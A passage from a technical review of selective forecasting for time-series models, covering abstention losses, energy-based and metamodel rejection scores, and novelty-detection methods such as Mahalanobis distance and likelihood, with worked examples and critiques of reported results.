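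Their network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It first trains with the Gaussian loss of an ordinary variance head. After this warm-up, they set a constant κ to the 90th percentile of σ on validation data and switch to a new loss:

loss = −q · log p(y) − α · log q, where q = min(1, κ²/σ²)

Here p(y) is the density that the predicted normal distribution gives to the outcome y. When σ is below κ, q is 1 and the loss is the same as before. If κ = 2 and the network outputs σ = 4, then q = 0.25, so the example's ordinary loss is multiplied by 0.25 and the second term adds α · log 4 ≈ 1.39α. The setting α therefore controls the penalty for uncertainty. If it were zero, the network could greatly reduce the loss by making σ huge everywhere.

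An ordinary variance head already learns little from examples with a large predicted variance, which *DeepUQ* treats as a fault. Barnes and Barnes strengthen this effect on purpose, since a forecast's accuracy doesn't matter if the system withholds it. An error's pull on the predicted mean is proportional to 1/σ² under the ordinary loss, and to 1/σ⁴ under theirs once σ exceeds κ.

The designer can fix α and accept whatever rejection rate training produces, or choose a rejection rate and let a feedback controller adjust α during training. In the second case, the network abstains when σ exceeds a percentile of the values recorded at the end of the warm-up, such as the 80th percentile for 80% coverage.

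Barnes and Barnes tested the method on artificial data, where they knew which examples were predictable. They compared it with the same kind of network trained with the ordinary Gaussian loss, rejecting the examples with the largest σ. In the main test, each input was a map of sea-surface temperature anomalies at 900 points. On the 29% of maps where a box in the eastern Pacific was warm enough, the outcome was a fixed function of the map. They shuffled the outcomes among the other maps, so that nothing in those maps could predict them.

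They trained 20 networks for each setting, with different random starting weights. The best abstention networks always had lower errors than the best ordinary ones, most clearly when coverage was below 30%. With α fixed at 0.1, the network's coverage was about 24%, close to the true share of 29%. In another test they corrupted 30% of the maps by setting many points to −4, and with α at 0.05 the network correctly rejected 30%. The training data also contained corrupted maps, so the network had learned to recognise this fault, and the test doesn't show that it would reject a new one.

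The abstention network's gains over the ordinary network were often small. This was true on a simple problem with one input, and the gap in the map experiment narrowed when Barnes and Barnes added a standard penalty on large weights. They call the ordinary variance head a simple and powerful method, and its rejection threshold can be changed after training. Whether the abstention network reaches the right rejection rate depends on α, which differed between tests, and they give no rule for choosing α when the true share of predictable cases is unknown. Their examples are also independent of one another, unlike overlapping windows from one series.

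### The Time-Energy Model and FiTEM

For time series, *The Time-Energy Model* (Brusokas, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence score to forecasters that output only a single best guess. The forecaster must have an encoder, which turns the context window into internal features, and a decoder, which turns those features into a forecast. In tests with five such forecasters on five benchmark datasets, selective forecasting reduced error by up to 49.1%.

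*FiTEM*, by Brusokas, Tirupathi and Pedersen, adapts the method to time-series foundation models. It uses Timer and TimerXL, which give point forecasts without quantiles. It adds a small network that reads the encoder's features together with a candidate future y and returns a number, the energy E(x, y). Low energy means the future fits the input window x. The network makes up 1% to 3% of the combined system's parameters, and training it, including any fine-tuning of the foundation model, usually took 5 to 20 minutes.

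In the standard theory of such models, the energy defines a probability density:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the integral of exp(−E(x, y)) over all possible futures, and dividing by it makes the density integrate to 1. Nobody can compute that integral in practice with a horizon of 48 steps, so lecture notes from the University of Washington recommend training methods that avoid it. FiTEM uses one of these, contrastive divergence, which compares the real future with a false one.

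The false future comes from Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards low energy:

y⁻ ← y⁻ − η · ∇E(x, y⁻) + noise

The gradient ∇E is the direction in which energy rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Each step moves the candidate downhill and then shakes it a little. The walk tends to end at a future that has low energy under the current network but did not happen. Write y⁺ for the future that did happen. The network then minimises

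loss = E(x, y⁺) − E(x, y⁻) + λ · (E(x, y⁺)² + E(x, y⁻)²)

The first two terms lower the energy of the real future and raise the energy of the false one. The squared terms keep both energies from growing without limit. The loss doesn't include the forecaster's errors, so the network learns only which futures fit a window. A later calibration step relates that fit to the size of the errors.

### Does high or low energy mean confidence?

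To score a forecast ŷ, FiTEM adds small random disturbances ε to it and compares the energies:

aggregated energy = average of E(x, ŷ + ε) − E(x, ŷ)

FiTEM issues the forecast if this number is at or below a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Low aggregated energy therefore counts as confidence.

That direction is hard to reconcile with the formula. Take a horizon of one step, and suppose the network has learned the ideal energy for a normally distributed outcome with mean m and variance s², which is (y − m)²/(2s²). If the disturbances have variance δ², then

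average energy around the forecast = ((ŷ − m)² + δ²) / (2s²)

aggregated energy = δ² / (2s²)

With δ² = 1, a predictable window with s² = 1 gets a score of 0.5, and an unpredictable one with s² = 25 gets 0.02. The rule would issue the unpredictable forecast first. The score also doesn't depend on the forecast ŷ in this ideal case, so a good forecast and a terrible one would score the same. Either the published formula has a sign reversed, or the energies that FiTEM learns are far from the ideal.

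Calibration may explain why the method can work even if high energies go with small errors. FiTEM divides aggregated energies into intervals and measures the average forecast error in each. It then ranks the intervals from lowest to highest error and adds up their shares of the forecasts until it reaches the target coverage. If high energies went with small errors, the high-energy intervals would rank first. The single threshold gives the same decisions as this ranking only if errors rise steadily with aggregated energy. Anyone who implements the method should check whether errors rise or fall with energy on data with known outcomes.

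### How much did FiTEM gain?

Brusokas and colleagues report error reductions of up to 56.4% at a target coverage of 10%, and up to 35.4% at a target of 50%. Actual coverage in these two results was lower, at 5.1% and 39.7% respectively, so the system withheld about 19 forecasts in 20 in the first case.

They tested the two foundation models on electricity-transformer temperatures from two Chinese counties and on exchange rates, with context windows of 96 steps. They trained the energy network on either 5% or 20% of each dataset, and either left the foundation model as it was or first fine-tuned it on the same data. This gives eight configurations. The table shows the average and range of their results, after averaging each configuration over the three datasets. Each reduction is relative to the same model's mean squared error without rejection.

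| Target coverage | Average error reduction | Range | Average actual coverage | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.6% | 4.2% to 56.4% | 19.2% | 5.1% to 34.3% |
| 30% | 25.2% | 7.0% to 41.3% | 31.6% | 10.6% to 60.4% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 3.0% to 35.4% | 50.5% | 38.9% to 70.0% |
| 70% | 14.3% | −0.5% to 26.9% | 59.6% | 45.8% to 84.8% |
| 90% | 9.3% | −1.6% to 21.4% | 77.0% | 66.2% to 98.0% |

The typical gain at a target of 50% was thus about half the headline figure. Gains at that target averaged 21.7% when the foundation model had been fine-tuned and 14.7% when it had not.

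The average actual coverage at a target of 50% is close to the target only because large misses in both directions cancel. Some of the misses may come from the intervals. Timer without fine-tuning, with 5% of the data, had the same error reduction (8.8%) and actual coverage (60.4%) at targets of 30% and 50%. This would happen if one interval held a large share of the forecasts, since the system has to accept or reject all the forecasts in an interval together. Setting the threshold at a percentile of scores on fresh windows, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do, would let coverage change in finer steps.

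Rejecting more forecasts did not always reduce error further. For TimerXL without fine-tuning and with 5% of the data, error fell by 28.1% when 41.8% of forecasts were kept, but by only 21.9% when 27.2% were kept. The additional forecasts that the stricter threshold rejected were, on average, better than those it kept. Brusokas and colleagues suspect that the energy network had too little data in this case. Yet with fine-tuned TimerXL, the larger training set gave worse results than the smaller one, which they tentatively attribute to overfitting.

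Every figure is the median of three training runs, which guards against one lucky run but gives little indication of how much the runs varied. More importantly, the FiTEM experiments include no other rejection score. They show that using the energy score is better than issuing every forecast, but a simple measure such as the disagreement between Timer and TimerXL might do as well. Brusokas and colleagues do report that the original Time-Energy Model performed significantly better than earlier selective deep-learning models. *Shapelets-Enriched Selective Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Tomar, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the selection on shapelets, which are short characteristic patterns in a series.

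### Learning from the forecaster's past errors

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model, the metamodel, to predict how badly a forecaster will do, based on the shape of the context window. The metamodel doesn't take the forecast as input, so the system can reject a window before running the forecaster.

The first step is to collect the forecaster's errors. At each of many past forecast origins, researchers train the forecaster on the observations up to that point and measure its error over the horizon that follows. Errors on windows the forecaster had already trained on would be too small to learn from.

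Next they replace each error with its rank within its own series. If a series has 9 scored forecasts and one has a larger error than 6 of the others, that error's rank is 6 / (9 + 1) = 0.6. Ranks have no units, so a metamodel can learn from thousands of series with different scales at once.

A software library then computes features of each context window, such as its trend, variability and the frequencies it contains. The metamodel is a set of boosted decision trees (many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it). It learns to predict the rank from these features, and the system rejects windows whose predicted rank is above a threshold.

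The input-only filters that Hendrickx and colleagues describe mostly detect novelty. The metamodel is an exception because it learns from past outcomes which kinds of window tend to precede large errors.

The experiments used monthly and quarterly series from three public datasets: the M1 and M3 forecasting competitions and a collection of tourism data. The two forecasters were neural networks, KAN and NHITS. Horizons were 6 months or 4 quarters, and context windows were twice as long. A 12-month window covers only one seasonal cycle, so its features can't show whether the seasonal pattern repeats from year to year.

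On held-out data from the collection used for training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual ranks was between 0.71 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Inácio and colleagues also tested the metamodel on a new collection, which is harder, either using it unchanged (zero-shot) or first adapting it with 30% of the new collection's forecast origins, all earlier than the test period.

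### Results after adaptation

The next table shows the average sMAPE of KAN's issued forecasts with an adapted metamodel. sMAPE scales each error by the sizes of the forecast and the outcome. The metamodel for the tourism series was originally trained on M1, and the one for M1 was originally trained on M3.

| Rejection score | Monthly tourism, 20% rejected | 40% | Quarterly tourism, 20% | 40% | M1 quarterly, 20% | 40% |
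|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all issued) | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Metamodel | 0.249 | 0.215 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| Variability of recent errors | 0.255 | 0.228 | 0.247 | 0.236 | 0.096 | 0.084 |
| Interval width | 0.304 | 0.325 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.133 | 0.131 |
| Oracle | 0.214 | 0.172 | 0.188 | 0.144 | 0.054 | 0.033 |

On monthly tourism data, rejecting 40% of forecasts with the metamodel lowered the error from 0.288 to 0.215. The oracle reached 0.172, so the metamodel achieved 63% of the largest possible reduction. On the quarterly M1 series, it achieved 92%. Results for NHITS were similar.

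Rejecting forecasts by interval width raised the error on monthly tourism data to 0.325, higher than the error from issuing every forecast. Inácio and colleagues did not take the interval from the forecaster. They built it from the errors of recent forecasts, rescaled by a robust measure of their spread, and averaged its width over the horizon. They did not test predicted variances, quantiles or ensembles, so this result doesn't show that a probabilistic forecaster's quantiles would fail in the same way.

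The choice of units may partly explain the failure, as it may for the interval widths that Hu and colleagues tested. The evaluation uses relative error. A score based on the variance of recent raw errors did just as badly, with 0.329 at 40% rejection. The score that did well measures the variability of recent sMAPE values, which are relative.

That score is a strong alternative to the metamodel. It needs no training, only a log of recent errors, and on monthly tourism data it achieved 52% of the largest possible reduction at 40% rejection. For NHITS on the quarterly M1 series, it beat the metamodel at rejection rates of 5% and 10%. Averaged over rejection rates, the metamodel was significantly closer to the oracle than every other score in all settings except this one, where its difference from the variability score was not significant. But the log is always out of date. With a six-month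 horizon, the latest forecast whose full error is known was made six months ago, while the metamodel uses the most recent months as input.

The rejection rates in the table are targets. Inácio and colleagues set each threshold on earlier windows from the new collection and applied it to the test windows, but they report only the errors, not the actual rejection rates. If the metamodel rejected more than 40% of the test forecasts, its error would look better than it should beside that of an oracle that rejects exactly 40%. Results for SelectiveNet and FiTEM show that actual rates can differ widely from their targets.

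### Results without adaptation

In zero-shot transfer, the metamodel ranked the windows less accurately than on data from its own collection, and in some cases ranking them by the variability of recent errors was slightly more accurate. Adaptation improved the metamodel's ranking in every setting.

The next table divides KAN's error with no rejection by its error at the strictest rejection level. A ratio of 10 means the few forecasts still issued had a tenth of the original error, and a ratio below 1 means their error was higher than the original.

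| Metamodel trained on → used on | Zero-shot | Adapted | Variability of recent errors | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 monthly → M1 monthly | 10.06 | 14.23 | 1.71 | 0.67 |
| M3 quarterly → M1 quarterly | 9.38 | 11.77 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| M1 monthly → monthly tourism | 2.58 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 0.50 |
| M1 quarterly → quarterly tourism | 2.92 | 3.28 | 1.64 | 1.33 |

Even without adaptation, the metamodel could pick out a small set of reliable forecasts. It did this much better between the two competition collections than from M1 to tourism. This fits Inácio and colleagues' explanation for poor transfer, that the features in the training collection may not be representative of the new one. Results at the strictest level are also the noisiest, because few forecasts are left to average.

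### What a predicted rank leaves out

Ranking errors within each series makes transfer possible, but it discards their size. Suppose a shop's forecasts of truffle sales are always off by at least 40%, and its forecasts of milk sales never by more than 4%. Both series have the same set of ranks. A metamodel that predicted these ranks perfectly and rejected the worst fifth of each series would withhold some milk forecasts and issue most of the truffle forecasts, even though every truffle forecast is worse than every milk forecast. The method suits a user who wants to know when a given series is hard to forecast, but finding out which series are hard requires an estimate of the error itself.

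For the same reason, a designer can't compare a predicted rank directly with c, the penalty for abstaining. If having no forecast is as bad as a 10% error, the designer can't tell from a rank of 0.8 whether the expected error is above or below 10%. Ranks would first have to be converted back into errors using each series' own record. Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates relative risk and gives no probabilistic guarantee, and they propose combining it with conformal prediction, a technique for calibrating predictions on held-out data.

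They also warn that rejection becomes less reliable when the series are short, and that it depends on how representative the metamodel's training data is. Adaptation helps, but the adaptation data came from the same series as the test data, shortly before the test period. A sudden change after that would be as new to the metamodel as to the forecaster. The metamodel is tree-based, so it may give an unfamiliar window a low rank simply because the nearest training windows were easy to forecast, and this can't be detected from the rank alone.

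## How can a forecaster tell that an input is unlike its training data?

Predicted variances, ensembles and metamodels can all miss an unfamiliar window, so a novelty detector compares the input window directly with the training windows. Its designer has to decide which differences should count as novel.

### What makes a window unfamiliar

Almost every input window differs in some way from the training data. A week of hourly electricity readings, for example, never repeats exactly. A useful detector therefore has to ignore some differences and respond to others.

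The level and scale of a time series drift over time. If a town's electricity demand grows by 3% a year, it is 34% higher after ten years, and a detector that uses raw values may reject every window even though the daily pattern hasn't changed. Many forecasters rescale each context window by its own mean and standard deviation, which is called instance normalisation. The growth doesn't affect a detector that uses the rescaled windows, but that detector would also miss when demand nears the capacity of the local grid and starts to behave differently.

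A hot week in July looks unusual compared with the previous three months but normal compared with the previous July, so the comparison has to cover at least one full year. A window can also have an unusual shape even when every value in it is normal. If demand peaks at 3 a.m. and bottoms out at 6 p.m., checking one reading at a time won't reveal the anomaly, because each reading is within the usual range.

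Consecutive windows also overlap. Two 168-hour windows that start an hour apart share 167 readings, so a year of data yields more than 8,000 windows but only 52 that don't overlap. One faulty reading stays in the input for 168 consecutive forecast origins and can cause a week of rejections.

Research on classifiers avoids some of these difficulties by using labels. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain*, call a series out-of-distribution (OOD) only if it belongs to a category absent from the training data. In a system that recognises activities, they treat a runner's stumble as an anomaly because the runner is still running, but a fall as OOD because the runner no longer is. A forecaster has no such categories, and its training data may not show what follows either event.

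### Mahalanobis distance in an autoencoder's latent space

The novelty test of Feng and colleagues uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress windows and rebuild them. The encoder turns a window x into a short list of latent numbers, z. More exactly, it outputs a mean m(x) and a variance s²(x) for each latent number, which together define a normal distribution q(z | x). The decoder tries to rebuild the window from a z drawn from that distribution. Training minimises

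loss = average of −log p(x | z) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the window poorly. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as q(z | x) moves away from a standard normal distribution, so it keeps the latent values near zero unless moving them improves the reconstruction.

After training, the designer runs all N training windows through the encoder and summarises the results with a mean vector and a covariance matrix:

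m̄ = average of m(xᵢ)

C = average of [diag(s²(xᵢ)) + (m(xᵢ) − m̄)(m(xᵢ) − m̄)ᵀ]

The Mahalanobis distance of a new window is its distance from m̄, measured relative to the spread of the training windows in each direction:

D(x) = √[(m(x) − m̄)ᵀ C⁻¹ (m(x) − m̄)]

The system rejects the window if D(x) exceeds a threshold. It no longer needs the decoder.

Suppose there are two latent numbers with variances 4 and 0.25, no correlation and a mean of (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are

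D(2, 0) = √(2²/4) = 1

D(0, 2) = √(2²/0.25) = 4

The first point is one standard deviation from the training mean in a direction where training windows vary a lot, while the second is four standard deviations away in a direction where they hardly vary.

The same formula also detects unusual combinations of ordinary values, because it accounts for correlations. If two latent numbers each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, while (1, −1) has a distance of 4.47, even though each of its coordinates is only one standard deviation from the mean.

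How unusual a given D is depends on the number of latent dimensions. If the latent means follow a normal distribution with covariance C, the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions. A distance of 4 or more would then occur in about one in 3,000 windows with two dimensions, but a distance of 4 would be typical with sixteen. Feng and colleagues also include the encoder's own variances in C, which makes their distances somewhat smaller. On a dataset of electricity-transformer temperatures, with a horizon of 96 steps, they rejected 2% of forecasts with a threshold of 26.2 and 16% with a threshold of 22.3. These rates include forecasts rejected by their ambiguity test, whose threshold they lowered at the same time. Such thresholds don't transfer to another encoder, so a designer should set the threshold as a percentile of D on held-out familiar windows.

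The distance reflects only differences that the encoder preserves. If no training window contains a fast oscillation, the encoder may not learn to represent one, and it may map an oscillating window to the same place as a smooth one. Feng and colleagues also leave the new window's own variance, s²(x), out of the distance, so a strange window does not score higher when the encoder outputs a large variance for it.

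### Nearest neighbours and reconstruction error

A single mean and covariance describe one cluster, but seasonal data often form several. Suppose one latent number lies between −3.5 and −2.5 on heating days and between 2.5 and 3.5 on cooling days, with equal numbers of each. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3. A window at 0 resembles neither season, but its Mahalanobis distance of 0 makes it look more typical than an ordinary cooling day at 3, which has a distance of about 1.

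A nearest-neighbour detector handles this case correctly. Its score is the distance from the new window's features to those of the closest, or k-th closest, training window. The window at 0 scores 2.5, and the cooling day scores almost nothing. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) uses the single closest training example and compares directions in feature space rather than distances. The drawback is that the system has to store and search the features of the whole training set.

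When training windows overlap, the nearest neighbour of each window is usually the same window shifted by one step, so distances within the training set are tiny. A threshold based on those distances would reject nearly every later input. The designer can instead base the threshold on distances between the training windows and a later block of familiar data, starting at least one window length after the training data ends.

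A detector can also score an input by its reconstruction error. It learns to compress and restore training examples, then measures how much a new input differs from its restored version. *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) includes a version that works on a classifier's internal features. It uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the training features vary most, projects a new example's features onto those directions, and measures what the projection loses.

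If the training features lie along the line where both coordinates are equal, projecting (3, 3) onto that line leaves it unchanged, so its reconstruction error is 0. The point (1, −1) projects to (0, 0), so its error is 1.41. But (30, 30) also has an error of 0, even if no training value exceeded 5. Reconstruction error can therefore miss a familiar pattern at a size not seen in training, which Mahalanobis distance would catch.

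Neural autoencoders can also reconstruct kinds of input they were never trained on. Belkhouja and colleagues trained one autoencoder on each of six datasets, including heart sounds and brain signals, and tested them on series from other datasets. On brain recordings of finger movements, only two of the six had the high error that a detector needs. On recordings of speech movements, the five autoencoders trained on other data had average errors between 0.002 and 0.137, which overlaps with their range of 0.006 to 0.044 on their own kind of data.

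### Why likelihood can be highest for the wrong inputs

A generative model learns a probability density p(x) for whole inputs. Rejecting low-density inputs, seemingly the most direct test of novelty, can fail completely because the model may assign higher density to novel inputs than to ones like its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) by training a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and computing the likelihood of photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the typical house number was about 2^3300 times as likely under the model as the typical animal or vehicle.

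The same happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood.

A simple case shows how this can occur even when the density is exactly right. Suppose the 168 readings in a window are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

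log p(x) = −84 log(2π) − ½ · (sum of squared readings)

In a typical window the sum of squares is about 168, so the second term is −84. If the sensor breaks and returns 0 all week, the second term is 0. This flat window is the single most likely one, about 10^36 times as likely as a typical window. The process would still practically never produce a window close to it, because there are vastly more possible windows whose squares sum to about 168.

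Real readings are not independent, but the analysis by Nalisnick and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For a restricted class of models, they explain the likelihood gap by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model. Data with a similar mean but less variance than the training data can get a higher likelihood. A Mahalanobis test on the raw readings would also miss the flat window, because the window's distance from the mean is 0. Ordinary windows have a distance of about 13, so a test that also rejects windows too close to the mean would detect it.

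*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that the failures also occur because many density models fit the same training data, and a single fitted model doesn't show how much they differ on other inputs. Comparing several models can help with this problem, but not with the broken sensor, where even the exact density is misleading.

Researchers have proposed many corrections to the likelihood, but a correction that helps detect one kind of unfamiliar input can make another kind harder to detect. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several corrections on an autoencoder trained on clothing images. It reports AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.165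 on handwritten digits and 1.000 on random noise. Correcting for the complexity of each image raised the AUROC on digits to 0.932 but lowered it on noise to 0.490.

### Seasonal ratio scoring

Belkhouja and colleagues designed a correction for time series called seasonal ratio scoring, which works with a classifier and needs labelled training data. For each class y, such as "running", they join all the training series end to end and apply STL, a standard procedure that splits a series into a repeating pattern, a trend and a remainder. They use the repeating pattern, including the average trend, as the class pattern S. Subtracting S from a series x leaves the remainder r = x − S.

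They train one variational autoencoder on the series and another on the remainders. Both estimate likelihoods given the class, and the score is

seasonal ratio = p(x | y) / p(r | y)

For a new series, y is the class that the classifier predicts. The system accepts the series if its ratio is within λ standard deviations of the average training ratio. It treats a series as novel if the ratio is too high or too low, because unfamiliar series produced both in the experiments. The pseudocode divides the logarithms of the likelihoods, which gives different numbers from this definition.

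Belkhouja and colleagues argue that the two likelihoods are equal for familiar series and unequal for OOD ones. But subtracting a fixed pattern only shifts the series, so with exact densities their ratio would be 1 for every input. Any other value must come from errors in the two estimated densities. The score probably works for much the same reason as ensemble disagreement, because two models trained on equivalent data agree where they had training examples and may diverge elsewhere.

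Series of the same class often differ in speed or timing, which blurs the pattern. A variant of the method first uses dynamic time warping to stretch, compress or shift each series so that it lines up with S. The next table shows AUROC averaged over unfamiliar datasets from the same domain as the training data. Likelihood regret, an earlier correction, needs extra training for every new input.

| Training data | Plain likelihood | Likelihood regret | Seasonal ratio | Seasonal ratio, aligned |
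|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech movements | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Heart signals (ECG) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Cricket gestures | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Brain signals (EEG) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Heart sounds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ERing sensor | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The aligned version is best or tied for best in five of the six rows, but on brain signals it barely improves on plain likelihood, and without alignment the seasonal ratio does worse. Belkhouja and colleagues also tested the aligned version on a larger collection of datasets, where it beat likelihood regret in 62% of the same-domain comparisons and lost in 22%. Some of the losses were large. When the training data were handwritten digits recorded as pen movements, likelihood regret separated every unfamiliar dataset perfectly, while the aligned seasonal ratio had an AUROC of about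 0.70.

The test may also be easier than it looks, because unfamiliar series that were shorter than the training series or had fewer variables were padded with zeros, and a detector could respond to the zeros alone. Random noise is an even weaker test. Likelihood regret had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on noise for all six training datasets, including those where it did badly on real series.

A forecaster could replace the class with something it always has, such as the day of the week, but it would still have to choose λ. Belkhouja and colleagues tune λ for detection accuracy on validation data, which requires examples of the novel inputs that the system is supposed to detect without having seen any.

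### Benchmarks on time series

Gungor and colleagues disagree with Lunardi and colleagues about how to test a detector. For each of 13 datasets with several variables, Gungor and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the classes and treated the other half as unfamiliar. They think using a different dataset as the unfamiliar data makes the test too easy, since brain recordings and industrial sensor data, for example, differ in many obvious ways. Most detectors borrowed from image recognition did poorly on their benchmark. Detectors that model the classifier's internal features did better, especially the one based on principal components.

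That detector tended to work better when the classifier was more accurate. Its AUROC had a correlation of 0.89 with the classifier's accuracy on familiar classes. If the same holds for forecasting, features from a poor forecaster would make a poor novelty detector.

Lunardi and colleagues object that splitting one dataset keeps the sensor, recording procedure and processing the same, whereas in practice these often change. They trained on each of 158 datasets in turn and treated all the others as unfamiliar. The next table covers unfamiliar datasets of the same general type as the training data, for example when both contain heart recordings. The false acceptance rate is the share of unfamiliar series accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

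| Detector | AUROC, one variable | False acceptance | AUROC, several variables | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.54 | 67% | 0.55 | 63% |
| Mahalanobis, ordinary classifier | 0.92 | 16% | 0.88 | 18% |
| Mahalanobis, HyperTF | 0.94 | 13% | 0.98 | 6% |

HyperTF, the method Lunardi and colleagues propose, trains a classifier on both the raw series and its frequencies, scales the features to length 1 and pulls each class towards its own direction. Most of the improvement over top-class probability, the classifier's own confidence, came from switching to a distance. On one HyperTF network trained with additional examples of unfamiliar data, Mahalanobis distance on normalised features had an AUROC of 0.98 and nearest neighbours 0.97, while top-class probability had only 0.47, about the same as guessing.

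Datasets of a different type from the training data were usually easier to detect than those of the same type. One exception was the audio group, where Mahalanobis distance, with an ordinary classifier and one variable, had an AUROC of only 0.75, compared with 0.92 on datasets of the same type. A human label such as "audio" doesn't determine how far apart two datasets are in feature space.

A detector with a good AUROC can still reject many inputs needlessly when novelty is rare. Suppose 1% of windows are novel and a detector accepts 95% of familiar windows and 16% of novel ones, as the Mahalanobis detector does on single-variable data. In 10,000 windows, it rejects 84 of the 100 novel ones but also 495 familiar ones, so only about one in seven rejected windows is novel.

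Both benchmarks leave out the most common kind of change in forecasting, in which a single series gradually starts to behave differently. They also use separate, labelled recordings, while a forecaster receives overlapping windows without class labels. Their results favour feature distances over classifier confidence, but are weak evidence of how often a distance-based detector would miss novel inputs in a stream of forecasts.

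### When the pretraining data are huge or undisclosed

Gungor and colleagues listed the lack of large pretrained models among the obstacles to novelty detection for time series. Foundation models now provide ready-made features. *THEMIS* (2025) passes series through the encoder of one such model, Chronos, without changing its weights, and gives the resulting features to a standard outlier detector. This avoids training a feature extractor for each new dataset. *THEMIS* detects anomalies in a series, but the same features could also help reject forecasts.

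"Unlike the training data" is a vague condition for a foundation model. A corpus that mixes heart rates, traffic and share prices is so varied that few windows would look distant from it if it were summarised by a single mean and covariance. Nearest-neighbour distances can also mislead. After instance normalisation, a short, smooth window is likely to have a close match somewhere among millions of others, but the match may come from a series that behaves quite differently. For example, a slow rise in a reservoir's level can look identical to a slow rise in a share price, even if the two series then develop differently.

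If the corpus is undisclosed, a user can't compute either score. The developer could still publish a summary of it. For features with 768 numbers, the mean and covariance contain about 296,000 distinct values, a small file that doesn't reveal individual series. Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, reduce the summary to one number. Their encoders have a probability distribution over each weight instead of a fixed value. They draw several sets of weights, run the same windows through the encoder with each set, and measure how much the features vary. Averaged over features and windows, this gives an uncertainty U, and the score is

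ratio = U on the new windows / U on the training data

A ratio of 1.5 means that the features vary 50% more on the new data than on the training data. The only training statistic the user needs is the stored denominator. Toure and colleagues use the ratio to choose among 17 small encoders trained on four datasets, so it hasn't been tested on a corpus as large as the one used for Chronos. The ratio describes a whole incoming dataset. Rejecting single windows would require the spread of U across training windows, because an average alone doesn't show which values are unusual. U may also stay low on unfamiliar windows, as may any estimate that a network makes of its own uncertainty.

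As a baseline, they compare datasets directly using eight statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, three percentiles, and the correlation of the series with itself 1, 5 and 10 steps earlier. They divide each difference by that statistic's standard deviation across the four training datasets, then take the root mean square of the results. A developer could publish these eight numbers for every source in a large corpus, but comparing them would not reveal a change in shape that leaves all eight the same.

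The user can also compare a new window with past windows for which the forecaster's errors are known, instead of with the pretraining corpus. The user computes features for all of these windows with the foundation model and measures the new window's distance from the past ones. The distance shows whether the forecaster has been tested on similar windows, which matters more to the user than whether the corpus contained them. However, this detector will reject windows that are new to the user but common in pretraining, even though the model may forecast them well.

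## Does an unfamiliar input mean a bad forecast?

A novelty detector measures how far a window lies from earlier windows. The user wants to avoid large errors, so it gives a useful rejection score only if forecasts get worse as the distance grows.

### Four cases

A window can be familiar or unfamiliar, and its forecast can be accurate or inaccurate. Road traffic provides an example of each combination.

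| | Accurate forecast | Inaccurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar window | The road is clear at 2 a.m., as on every other night | Traffic is building before the rush hour, and may keep moving or jam |
| Unfamiliar window | A long holiday halves the traffic but leaves its daily pattern intact | A bridge closes, and queues form at new times on a side road |

A perfect novelty detector accepts every case in the top row and rejects every case in the bottom row. A forecaster that relies on it would therefore issue the bad forecast before the rush hour and withhold the good one during the holiday.

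In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images to measure how often it would miss an image classifier's errors and how often it would reject correct answers. They tested it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object absent from training, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar images. It never rejected a correct answer in these tests, since a classifier can't be right about an object for which it has no label. It did reject correct answers when the images were only brightened, blurred or pixelated. For example, one classifier was right on 94% of the original photographs and 55% after a strong brightening, so rejecting all the brightened photographs would discard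 more correct answers than wrong ones.

Forecasting is more like the example of the brightened photographs. A forecasting model outputs numbers instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, so the correct answer is not missing from its possible outputs, and it can be accurate on any input window, however unfamiliar.

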